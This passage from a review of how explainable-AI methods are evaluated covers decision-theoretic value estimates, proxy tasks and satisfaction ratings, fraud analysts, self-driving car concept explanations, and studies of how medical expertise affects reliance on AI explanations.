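Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied the biopsy utilities, with *e* set to 0.5, to hospital records and chest X-rays. Blood tests determined whether each patient had the disease, cardiac dysfunction. They fine-tuned a radiology model to predict the disease and produced four kinds of explanation: LIME scores, SHAP scores, the most similar case with the same predicted label, and the most similar case with the other label.

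The theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly 25% of the score without any signal, so there was room for explanations to help. The researchers also calculated how well an ideal agent would do with only the explanation. Both kinds of similar case carried more information than LIME or SHAP, but all four fell far short of 0.12, so a doctor would still have to get most of the useful information from the X-ray. This ranking may not match the ranking for real doctors, because a method that carries little information may still direct a doctor's attention to the right part of the image.

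The estimate of what doctors already achieve is less convincing, because no doctor in the demonstration decided whether to do a biopsy. The researchers derived the "human" decisions by applying rules to radiologists' written reports. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that these decisions gave the ideal agent almost no useful information. The rules, or the choice of *e*, may explain this better than the radiologists' abilities do. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, also used labels from radiologists' reports to predict cardiac dysfunction, but scored probabilities instead of a single yes-or-no choice. In their analysis, the reports added information to each of five AI models.

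Guo, Ustun and Hullman point out that people who see the full X-rays, as radiologists do, might beat even the 0.12 benchmark. Each X-ray is unique, so an agent who learned from individual images could memorise the answers and appear perfect. To prevent this, they grouped similar images into clusters and let the agent see only the cluster. They recommend showing participants in any follow-up study the clustered information too. That would make the comparison fair but the task much less like radiology.

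### Reviews, house prices and a model audit

Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed two older experiments that did involve real people. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were poor at it without help, so they had a lot of room to improve. Heat maps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting words at random also raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlap, so much of the improvement may have had little to do with what the heat maps showed about the model.

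The other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, asked people whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Almost none of the explanations added information to the decisions people made without them, and the effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo, Ustun and Hullman say their calculation would have predicted this failure. The fit is encouraging, but they made the calculation after the results were known.

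Guo, Wu and colleagues ran a stronger test and preregistered their predictions. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices from six features, two of which had meaningless names and altered scales so participants could make little use of them. One AI used all six features and the other used only the four people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's inputs to make the two about equally accurate. Participants guessed each price on their own and later revised their guess with the AI's prediction. Some also saw SHAP scores, and others saw SHAP scores with highlights on the features that supplied the most information missing from people's own guesses.

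| Reduction in average error, in percentage points | Prediction only | SHAP | SHAP with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with all six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| AI with four features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

Plain SHAP scores made no clear difference with either AI. The highlights helped when the AI had information that people lacked. With the other AI, people improved less with the highlights than with the prediction alone, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. Averaged over the three displays, the AI with the extra information had no significant advantage. The researchers built the gap in people's knowledge into the task, so the experiment shows that this kind of targeting can work, but not how often real tasks have such a gap.

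The framework also applies to mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal calculations. Guo, Ustun and Hullman trained two small language models, one on toxic comments and one on non-toxic comments. The auditor had to judge from an input and one model's output whether that model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Each explanation described in words between one and five of the most important features.

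For an ideal agent, the value of the explanation rose up to three features and then levelled off, leaving a gap of only about 4% of the theoretical value. The actual auditor, the language model Qwen3-14B, gained much less. Its accuracy did not change with one or two features, and rose by 2, 3 and 4 percentage points with three, four and five. The auditor used little of the available information, so better training or instructions might help more than further features. The result covers only one language model as the audience, and the same model also wrote the descriptions of the features. A human auditor might read them quite differently.

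### Comparing signals for every purpose at once

A hospital could avoid these calculations if one signal were best for every decision. In the early 1950s, the mathematician David Blackwell showed that one signal is at least as good as another for every decision problem exactly when someone can produce the second from the first, by processing it or adding noise, without any further knowledge of the true state. The second signal is then called a garbling of the first. Proposition 1 follows from this theorem because an explanation is a garbling of the features and the prediction.

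Most pairs of signals don't meet this condition. We can compare the sign on the X-ray with an invented blood test that puts 20% of patients at a 90% risk and the rest at 15%. The overall risk is still 30%.

| Average score of an ideal doctor | *e* = 0.1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Sign on the X-ray | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Blood test | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

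The sign is better when *e* is low, because it identifies patients who certainly don't need a biopsy. The blood test is better when *e* is high, because it identifies patients who very probably do. A hospital therefore can't choose between them without knowing the costs and benefits of the biopsy.

Nobody can test every possible decision problem, but for a yes-or-no state it is enough to compare the signals at every risk threshold at which a decision-maker might switch actions. Guo, Wu and colleagues did this for their five chest X-ray models in steps of one percentage point. VisionTransformer was the most informative at every threshold, and Inception v3 was the least. This is useful evidence for a hospital choosing a model, although all the patients came from one hospital in Boston.

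The Blackwell order assumes an ideal user, so it is a poor way to choose explanations for people. By this standard, a raw X-ray is at least as good as any heat map computed from it, and an encrypted message is as good as the original text.

### Where the framework is hard to apply

The calculations require a true state that someone can eventually check. Debugging can be made to fit. Guo, Ustun and Hullman treat the correct labels of new cases as the state, the repaired model as the action and its accuracy as the utility. Engagement is harder to fit because Kenny and colleagues' measure of it involves no correct answer. When a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether the refusal was fair, competent reviewers may disagree. Researchers could use a panel's verdict as the true state, but they would then be measuring agreement with the panel.

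Sometimes the state is clear but nobody knows which decision the user will face. Harding and colleagues suggest a proxy for such cases, called a manipulation game. The listener chooses something to change in order to alter the outcome, and is scored on how often that change would work across the possible situations. The loan applicant would try to pick the entry on the form that could most often reverse a decision if changed. The game resembles Doshi-Velez and Kim's proposed task of saying what would have to change in an input, and it has the same weakness as a proxy, because an applicant may know exactly which entry matters and be unable to change it.

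Utilities are often uncertain too. Doctors may disagree about *e*, or use different values for younger and older patients. Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose calculating the value of a signal at every threshold and reporting the lowest result. Over the full range from 0 to 1, the lowest result is always zero, because when *e* is 0 a doctor loses nothing by ordering a biopsy for everyone, so no signal can improve the score. The method becomes informative only once someone narrows the range. If the doctors agree that *e* lies between 0.2 and 0.5, the sign on the X-ray is worth at least 0.05. Doctors can narrow the range without agreeing on an exact utility, but they have to say roughly what the biopsy is for and how much it burdens the patient.

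Experts may also know things that the dataset leaves out. A doctor who has examined the patient can beat an ideal agent who has only the X-ray, so R(X) is no longer an upper limit. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest adding the doctors' decisions to the features and checking whether the ideal agent's score improves. If it does, the doctors have private information, and the researchers should use the higher score as the limit.

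This check can detect only knowledge that has already affected the doctors' decisions. Guo, Wu and colleagues give an example in which two signals are each useless alone but together determine the state, which is positive when exactly one of them is positive. Suppose one signal is a faint mark on the X-ray that the doctor has overlooked, and the other is something the patient mentioned. Without the mark, the patient's remark is useless, so it doesn't affect the doctor's decisions and the check finds no private information. A heat map that pointed to the mark would then help the doctor more than the researchers had thought possible.

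## Whether success for one purpose predicts success for another

Guo, Ustun and Hullman calculate estimates of how much an explanation could improve a decision. Only an experiment can show how much real people gain from it, and researchers often save money by measuring something other than the decision. They ask people to predict the model's output, rate the explanation or do a simplified version of the job, or they count how often people agree with the AI. These shortcuts work only if explanations that score well on them also improve the outcome that matters. A few studies have measured both a shortcut and that outcome.

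### Predicting the model

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked about the fat content. A simulated AI helped them, and was wrong a quarter of the time. Everyone who saw explanations saw two types, one in each half of the session. One type showed four photographs of meals that the AI had classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised.

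The first experiment tested simulatability. Its 183 participants knew the true fat content of each meal and had to predict what the AI would decide. In the second experiment, 102 people had to decide for themselves whether fat made up more than a given share of the meal. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw the recommendation alone and 18 had no AI.

| Task | Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
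|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI | Trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI | Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding | Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding | Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Deciding | Trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Deciding | Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

People who had to predict the AI's output preferred the explanation that showed similar meals, while people who had to make a decision preferred the one that listed ingredients. A researcher who ran only the prediction experiment would therefore have been wrong about which explanation users prefer when making decisions. Preference was also a poor guide to performance in the decision task, because people were worse at catching the AI's mistakes with the explanation they preferred.

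The accuracy results count against the prediction task less than the paper's title implies. Neither experiment found a significant difference in overall accuracy between the two explanations, so the prediction task gave the right result on that measure. It did not reveal the similar meals' 15-point lead in cases where the AI was wrong, which is the difference that matters when the purpose is appropriate reliance. How much it matters depends on how often the AI fails. With an AI that was wrong a quarter of the time, these figures put the similar meals about 1.5 points ahead overall. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, the ingredient list would be about two points ahead, although that lead comes from a difference in cases where the AI was right (81% against 78%) that could easily be chance.

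Buçinca and colleagues think the cause is mental effort. Most participants in the prediction task said the ingredient list took more thought, but they couldn't do the task without thinking about the list. People who are deciding can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. A small follow-up gives this some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as the prediction group had. Talking about the explanations had presumably made them pay attention. If that is right, an interview can distort a test in much the same way as an artificial task.

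### Satisfaction and understanding

Asking people whether they are satisfied with an explanation is even easier. Researchers can check these ratings by including a placebic explanation, which sounds like an explanation but carries no new information. The idea comes from psychology, where Langer and colleagues found in the 1970s that people would accept an empty excuse for a small inconvenience. If satisfaction measures understanding, people should be less satisfied with a placebic explanation than with a real one.

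Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested this with 189 people in the United States. The participants had to choose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the state pension, given their marital status, benefit level and lifespan. They practised on ten cases, seeing the right answer after each one, and then did ten more without help. A third got no explanations. Another third got placebic ones, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run. The rest got what the researchers call actionable explanations, for example that this person will live a long time, so should claim late to get larger monthly payments.

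| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in practice, in years | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Average error in the test, in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

The group with actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than the placebic group. They also earned significantly larger bonuses than the group with no explanations, though the difference in error between those two groups fell just short of significance. Yet satisfaction with the AI was equivalent for actionable and placebic explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, so a survey of satisfaction alone would not have distinguished them. Ratings of how much the explanations had helped were somewhat higher for the actionable ones, but the study was too small to establish either a difference or an equivalence.

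An earlier experiment by the same team, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), taught people two chess tactics. One group received placebic explanations (that a move was the most advantageous one), another received actionable explanations (that it attacked the king and a rook at once), and a third received none. The placebic group did significantly better on the practice puzzles than the group without explanations. Once the help stopped, the placebic group had the lowest average score of the three and did significantly worse than the actionable group. Satisfaction did not differ between the groups. The test results come from only 70 people, after the researchers removed unfinished and very slow attempts, but they suggest that when the purpose is to teach, even performance can mislead if it is measured while people still have help.

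Placebic explanations did not raise satisfaction in either experiment, although Shymanski and colleagues had expected them to, so neither supports the popular belief that people like any explanation better than none. The problem with the ratings was that they barely changed with the explanations.

In the pension study, people who made smaller errors tended to be more satisfied with the practice section (a correlation of −0.39 between satisfaction and error) and to rate the explanations as more helpful (−0.32). But participants filled in the survey after the test, which had shown them their errors and their bonuses, so doing well may have made them satisfied. A correlation across people also doesn't show that ratings can be used to choose an explanation. Capable people may do well and feel satisfied whichever explanation they get. In that case, the most satisfied people will be the best performers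 even if people rate a good explanation no higher than an empty one.

This makes it hard to interpret studies that only collect ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people the output of standard explanation methods, such as SHAP charts and heat maps, in seven scenarios. Each person saw every chart with and without a text by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol on how to read it. The text raised agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. Trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The researchers preregistered their analysis, and the gains appeared in all seven scenarios.

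Those results are sound evidence of how people feel, but the study did not test whether participants understood the models or knew when to trust them. It also compared the texts only with no text, so a placebic text might have done as well. Besides helping people read the charts, the texts could include claims about accuracy, because the researchers had told the language model to mention any known improvements. The text for a factory heat map reported that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. A reader could reasonably trust the prediction more after that without understanding the heat map any better.

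### Agreement and accuracy

How often a person agrees with an AI does not show whether their trust in it is well placed, although researchers sometimes treat agreement as a sign that it is. Suppose an AI is right in 70 out of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a doctor agrees with it in 80. If all 20 disagreements fall on the AI's mistakes, the doctor gets 90 cases right. If they all fall on cases that the AI got right, the doctor gets only 50 right.

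*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) measured both agreement and accuracy. It used models that derive their answers from named concepts. Users could move a slider to change a concept, for example from absent to present, and see whether the answer changed. The inventors of these models had shown that replacing wrong concepts with the true ones makes the answers more accurate, but they did so in an automated test where no person had to decide which concepts were wrong.

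In the larger of two studies, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack, all but the first with an AI that suggested moves. A move counted as correct if a published strategy guide recommended it. One version of the AI was right 98.9% of the time. The other, which researchers had deliberately weakened, was right 81.3% of the time. Some players saw only the suggested move. Others also saw the concepts, such as their card total, and half of all the players could edit them.

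Players agreed with the AI 86.7% of the time when they edited concepts and 77.1% when they did not, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. Much of the difference in agreement comes from how Furby and colleagues counted it. They counted a player as agreeing if the player's move matched any of the AI's suggestions, before or after the edits. A player who moved the sliders until the AI suggested the move they already wanted to make would therefore count as agreeing. Players agreed with the AI's original suggestion about equally often whether they edited or not (76.7% and 77.1%).

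Simply showing the concepts worked better. With the stronger AI, players who saw concepts they couldn't edit made the right move 91.0% of the time, against 84.6% for players who saw only the suggestion. With the weaker AI, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The combined gain was statistically significant, and players also agreed with the AI more often. Agreement was a fair guide to accuracy here, as expected when an AI is nearly always right, because following it more often is then bound to help. But players with such an AI have little need of an explanation, and could do even better by always following the AI.

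The other study had 12 participants with expertise in dermatology, who each judged whether ten photographs showed melanoma or a harmless growth called seborrhoeic keratosis. The AI was right about 70% of the photographs, and all the participants could edit its concepts. The doctors agreed with its first answer on 66% of the photographs where they edited something and on 82% of the rest. Furby and colleagues took this to suggest that editing helped the doctors to trust the AI about as much as it deserved, but it is at least as likely that the doctors edited concepts mainly when they already disagreed with the diagnosis. Those who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time and those who didn't 78.0%, but with so few doctors the study could reliably detect only a very large effect. The edits often made the concepts more accurate but mostly did not improve the AI's diagnoses, so the benefit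 in the computer test did not carry over to people.

Editing was associated with less agreement among the doctors and more among the card players. Expertise might explain this, but the two studies also differed in subject, number of possible answers and accuracy of the AI, so they can't show which of these differences was responsible.

### A simplified job and the real one

Researchers who avoid all these substitutes by having professionals do their own work can still simplify that work in ways that change the result. The three fraud analysts described earlier took part in two experiments for the same merchant, with the same explanation methods. Jesus and colleagues reported the first in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021). Amarasinghe and colleagues designed the second to remove simplifications from the first.

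| | Earlier experiment | Later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent orders in the sample | 50% | 15%, the true share |
| Measure of a good decision | Accuracy and error rates | Revenue lost through wrong decisions |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass to a senior colleague |
| Explanations | SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter | The same three, plus random and irrelevant ones |
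| Orders in each condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with | 500 |
| Questions after each decision | Only about the explanations | The same in every condition |
| Interviews afterwards | No | Yes |

In the earlier experiment, the analysts worked faster with the risk score than with the order data alone but were much less accurate, and adding explanations restored much of the lost accuracy. In the later experiment, the score alone raised accuracy and the explanations did not raise it further. Only the pattern for speed was the same in both experiments. A merchant who had only the earlier results might have concluded that it was dangerous to show analysts a score without an explanation, which the later results did not support.

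Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the share of fraud may explain the different results, since analysts who expect mostly genuine orders may do badly when half are fraudulent. The effect of that share on how accuracy is calculated can't fully explain the difference. If the analysts in the later experiment had caught fraud and blocked genuine orders at the same rates in a half-fraudulent sample, their accuracy would have been about 69% with the score alone and 65% with LIME. The explanations would then have looked worse than the score alone, whereas in the earlier experiment they looked better. The analysts must therefore have behaved differently in the two experiments. Because so much of the design changed at once, and only three people took part, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

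The extra explanations in the later experiment were similar to placebos. Some listed random features, and others listed features that could hardly matter, such as the seconds in the time of the order. Wrong decisions cost 9.0% of revenue with the random features and 9.7% with the irrelevant ones, compared with 9.7% to 11.6% with the three genuine methods. None of these differences was significant. The analysts saw the false explanations last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations by then.

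Unlike the people in the pension study, the analysts noticed the difference in quality. They were less confident with the false explanations and thought less of the information on their screens. With LIME they said they were sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% when they had only the score. Their ratings would still have misled a merchant who used them to predict revenue, because the better explanations did not lead to better decisions. A rating can fail as a proxy either because people can't recognise a good explanation or because a good explanation doesn't help with the job.

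### Explanations for a self-driving car

Predicting what a model will do is an artificial task for someone judging the fat in a meal, but it is a large part of the job for a safety driver, who sits in a self-driving car during tests and takes over if the car does something dangerous. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) bases its evaluation on that job.

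They altered the network that plans the car's path so that it first labels the scene with concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and then chooses a path using only those labels. The labels are therefore faithful by design to how the network chooses, but in tests on recorded scenes, on average only 23% of the labels it reported were correct. A wrong label can still be useful to the driver, because the car will act on it.

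The researchers tested the system in a real car on a private track and waited for the car to do something surprising. In one test, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the explanation showed that the network had detected a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. In another test, the car always stopped for a cyclist, which looked reassuring, but the probability for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began to approach more slowly. A later analysis found that the planner received no information about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. A separate emergency system had been stopping the car. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, engineers could use the same information to repair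 the planner, although that is a different purpose and would need its own test.

An online survey then showed recordings of these events to nine drivers and engineers from the car company and 30 members of the public. Before and after seeing the explanations, they answered why the car had acted as it did and what it would do if something in the scene were different. Eight of the nine professionals and 27 of the 30 others gave better answers to the first question afterwards. In both groups, people whose understanding improved more also improved more at predicting what the car would do. In a further study with 100 people and recordings from public roads in Las Vegas, better understanding was again associated with better predictions, and also with greater awareness of the situation.

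This is the clearest case here of an easily collected measure, a multiple-choice question about causes, tracking a more important one. However, everyone in the survey answered the same questions twice, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. A placebic explanation would have been a useful comparison. Also, the obvious guess about each event was wrong, and the explanation corrected it. Nobody measured whether drivers took over sooner or avoided more collisions, and a driver who predicts the car correctly while watching a recording might still react too late on the road.

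### When a proxy is defensible

A proxy needs little justification when it involves most of what people do in the real job. Predicting what the car will do meets this standard for safety drivers, as does an unaided exam when the purpose is to teach. Satisfaction can also be a reasonable proxy when use is voluntary, since people may ignore an explanation they dislike. Buçinca and colleagues accept that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to use an AI's advice.

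Any other proxy needs evidence that it ranks explanations in the same order as the real outcome. Researchers can get this by testing several explanations on both measures with the same kind of users. Two explanations are too few, because a proxy unrelated to the real outcome would still put them in the right order half the time. With four, the chance of getting the whole order right by luck is 1 in 24. Most of the experiments described above compared only two or three, which can be enough to show that a proxy fails but provides little evidence that one works. The explanations must also differ in how much they improve the real outcome. The fraud experiment tested five, but none improved decisions, so there was no order for a proxy to predict.

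Including a placebic explanation is a simple first check on whether one measure can stand in for another. In the pension study, error in the unaided test differed between the placebic and actionable explanations but satisfaction with the AI did not, which is enough to rule out satisfaction as a proxy for learning. A measure can pass this check and still be a poor proxy, as the fraud analysts' ratings show.

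When the intended users are members of the public, a proxy task may save too little money to justify replacing a realistic decision task. Buçinca and colleagues paid each person $2 for about seven minutes of predicting the AI's output and $5 for about ten minutes of making decisions, for totals of $400 in the first experiment and $565 in the second. The case for a proxy is much stronger when the users are dermatologists or fraud analysts, whose time is expensive. It then makes sense to use a proxy to choose a few explanations for the professionals to test.

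## How knowledge of the subject changes the effect of an explanation

Results from testing explanations on members of the public may not apply to dermatologists, because the two groups may use explanations differently. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Orson Xu, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, says that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, so they catch a bad explanation. People without that training, he says, may use the same explanation to form their opinion, and a confident, plausible rationale can then mislead them.

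### Checking and conviction

Xu's account covers two easily confused effects of knowing dermatology. This knowledge lets a doctor check whether an explanation is correct, and it also makes the doctor more confident in a diagnosis before seeing the explanation.

Suppose an AI wrongly calls a harmless mole a melanoma, and a written rationale cites an irregular border. Before seeing the AI's answer, a lay person puts the risk of melanoma at 50% and a doctor puts it at 10%. If both treat the answer and its rationale as tripling the odds of melanoma, the lay person's estimate rises to 75% and the doctor's to 25%. Only the lay person now thinks melanoma is likely, because the doctor started with a lower estimate, not because the doctor checked anything.

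The same conviction would stop the doctor from changing the diagnosis when the mole is a melanoma and the AI is right. A doctor who checks whether the border is irregular, as the AI claims, would dismiss the rationale if it is not and take it seriously if it is. Checking therefore helps the doctor reject bad advice and accept good advice, while conviction leads the doctor to reject both. To distinguish checking from conviction, researchers have to report what experts do when the AI is right as well as when it is wrong.

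### The public and family doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct study of the question. It reports one online experiment with 623 members of the public and another with 153 primary care physicians, the doctors patients usually see first. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 under a new title. The details below come from the preprint. Its main figures for the public match those in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the published version from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI.

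| | Public | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Melanoma or harmless mole? | Name the three likeliest diagnoses |
| Photographs per person | 12 | 12 |
| Share the AI got right | 83% | About 79% |
| Accuracy without AI | 69.7% | 11.5% for the first diagnosis, 16.1% for any of the three |

Each participant saw one of four kinds of AI output. One was the bare prediction, which gave a diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it and served as the AI-only control. The other three each added one thing to this: a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar images with the predicted diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a large language model (LLM) that can process images.

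The classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V only had to give reasons for that diagnosis, right or wrong. It had no access to the classifier's calculations, so it could only justify the diagnosis. The researchers also told it to list only criteria it was certain of, and they acknowledge that their prompt may have made it sound more confident.

Some participants made their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's output and could revise their diagnosis. Others saw the output from the start and later reconsidered with it hidden. This table shows the changes, in percentage points, for participants who made their own diagnosis first.

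| Change in accuracy | Bare prediction | Heat map | Similar cases | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, AI right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| Public, AI wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| Public, all photographs | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |
| Physicians, first diagnosis | +25.8 | +21.6 | +21.0 | +17.7 |
| Physicians, any of three diagnoses | +45.0 | +48.8 | +43.8 | +36.9 |

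### What the explanations did to the public

Members of the public followed the AI more closely as the output became richer, and most closely with the LLM explanation. This increased both the gain when the AI was right and the loss when it was wrong, as one would expect if people were using the explanation to form an opinion.

The evidence for a difference between explanations is weaker than it appears from the table. Compared with the bare prediction, neither the LLM explanation's extra gain when the AI was right (p = 0.183) nor its extra loss when the AI was wrong (p = 0.108) was significant. The gap between the two situations was significantly wider with the LLM explanation, by 11.3 points (p = 0.032), but this result would not stay significant after a simple correction for comparing three explanations with the same control. The evidence for the general pattern of people following the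 AI when it was wrong is much stronger, since the pattern appeared with every kind of output, including the bare prediction.

Three dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people gained about 12 points more from an LLM explanation than from a heat map, and about 9 points more than from similar cases. A poor LLM explanation still reads well, so it may be less confusing than a poor heat map. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. The mole did look irregular, so a lay person had little reason to doubt the diagnosis.

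Whether the LLM explanation was good or bad for the public depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its errors do. If people always reacted as they did here, the LLM explanation would lead them to more correct answers than the bare prediction whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. The AI in the experiment was right much more often than that, so the LLM explanation had the best overall result. But if misleading one person did ten times as much harm as helping one person did good, the AI would have to be right more than about 93% of the time for the explanation to do more good than harm, and the AI in the experiment was less accurate than that.

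Total accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes the AI prevented. Almost all the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. For melanomas it rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. The AI spared people some needless worry, but there is no sign that it helped them find more cancers.

### Physicians and the bare prediction

Physicians gained most from the prediction alone and least from the LLM explanation, the opposite order from the public. Their accuracy also hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whichever output they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own training and resisted the AI's errors.

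The evidence for this reversed order is weak. Physicians scored 8.1 points higher with the bare prediction than with the LLM explanation, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.268 in the text and 0.205 in a supplementary table), and its 95% interval runs from 21 points higher to 4 points lower. Which condition comes first also depends on the measure. If the right diagnosis counts anywhere in a physician's list of three, physicians do better with heat maps than with the bare prediction. LLM explanations come last on both measures, but Zewe's summary that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction" holds for only one of them.

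Physicians who saw LLM explanations were, however, better at telling which of their own diagnoses to trust. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49, against 0.08 without any AI, a significant difference. Among the public, LLM explanations weakened this correlation when the AI was wrong. A doctor deciding which patients to send to a specialist needs to know when a diagnosis is likely to be wrong. LLM explanations might therefore be the most useful type for referrals even though they helped accuracy least, but the study did not test this.

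### How much physicians had to lose

Xu and colleagues warn that the two experiments are not directly comparable, because they gave each group a task to suit its training. The public chose between two answers and could get half of the photographs right by guessing. The physicians had to name a disease, with a list of 445 to help them enter their answers, and on their own they ranked the correct disease first only 11.5% of the time.

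This low starting point limits what the experiment can show about resilience. If physicians found the photographs that the AI got wrong about as hard as the rest, copying all the AI's mistakes would have lowered their accuracy by at most 11.5 points. With LLM explanations, members of the public lost roughly 30% of their originally correct answers. The same rate among physicians would have lowered their accuracy by only about 3.5 points.

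The experiment was too small to detect a drop of that size. About half of the 153 physicians decided before seeing the AI's output, and each saw two or three photographs that the AI got wrong. That makes fewer than 200 decisions, and only about 20 of them would have been correct initially, or about five for each kind of output. When the AI was wrong, the 95% interval for the difference between the LLM explanation and the bare prediction extended about 12 points either way.

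Accuracy also doesn't measure most of the deference that may have occurred. If a physician writes down a wrong diagnosis and then switches to another wrong one that the AI suggests, they have followed bad advice, but they score zero both before and after. This can't happen when there are only two possible answers, because a person who disagrees with a wrong AI must be right. To measure physicians' resistance to wrong advice, the researchers would need to report how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses, including when their own first diagnosis was also wrong.

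The results for correct advice suggest conviction at least as much as checking. The analysis concentrates on photographs of the four main diseases. The AI was right on 80% of these, so a physician who always copied it would have scored about 80%. With the AI's help, physicians put the right diagnosis first only about 33% of the time, although they included it somewhere in their list about 60% of the time. Many seem to have kept their own first choice and added the AI's suggestion below it. This habit is sensible for a doctor who is considering several possibilities, and it protects against wrong advice, but it also gives little weight to correct advice.

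### Medical students on the same task

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the different tasks. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This is the study's best evidence that medical training matters, because both groups saw the same kinds of photographs and used the same AI.

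Part of this evidence, however, depends on an odd definition. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they got wrong every photograph that the AI got wrong. Physicians were 6.7 percentage points less likely than students to fall into this group, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 13.0. But people can miss the same photographs as the AI without following it. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each photograph would miss two such photographs 78% of the time, and so count as deferential. Students who know less dermatology would miss both more often.

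The same problem affects the finding that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. Before they saw any AI output, deferential members of the public were right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. Weaker performers are more likely to get the cases that are hard for the AI wrong even without its influence, so the definition of "deferential" would produce some of this gap even if nobody followed the AI.

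Resistance also did not increase steadily with experience, although Columbia DBMI reports that it "scaled directly" with time in practice. In the preprint's combined analysis of students and physicians, people with 10 to 20 years of experience were 16 points less likely to be deferential than those with one to three years. The differences for people with 5 to 10 years (4 points) and more than 20 years (3 points) were not significant. However, people who knew more about skin disease were less deferential, as were those who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking. The test used puzzles about printers and mouldy bread rather than medicine, so part of the apparent effect of medical expertise may come from a general habit of reflective thinking.

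### Seeing the AI's answer first

If experts resist errors by comparing the AI's answer with their own opinion, they should resist less well when they see that answer before forming an opinion. The results tend to support this. When the AI's output came first, the deferential share was 19 points higher among physicians with LLM explanations and about 8 points higher on average among the public.

The evidence that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's is less clear than Xu and colleagues say. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, the difference among physicians with LLM explanations was 12 points and not significant (p = 0.150), and none of the differences among the public was significant either. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, for both groups. Asking doctors to decide first takes little effort and fits the proposed mechanism, so it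 may well be worth doing, but this experiment does not show that it leads to better diagnoses.

### Radiologists and other doctors

A doctor who counts as an expert in one study may be counted as a novice in another. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who had clinical experience but did not specialise in reading X-rays. In Xu and colleagues' study, similar generalists were the experts.

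Gaube and colleagues gave radiologists and non-radiologists the same X-rays, so this comparison avoids the difference in tasks. The 222 doctors received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from an AI or from a human. On some X-rays, an annotation also marked the abnormality. The annotations raised the non-radiologists' accuracy to about the radiologists' level, and the non-radiologists rated the annotated advice more highly. The annotations had no significant effect on the radiologists' accuracy or ratings.

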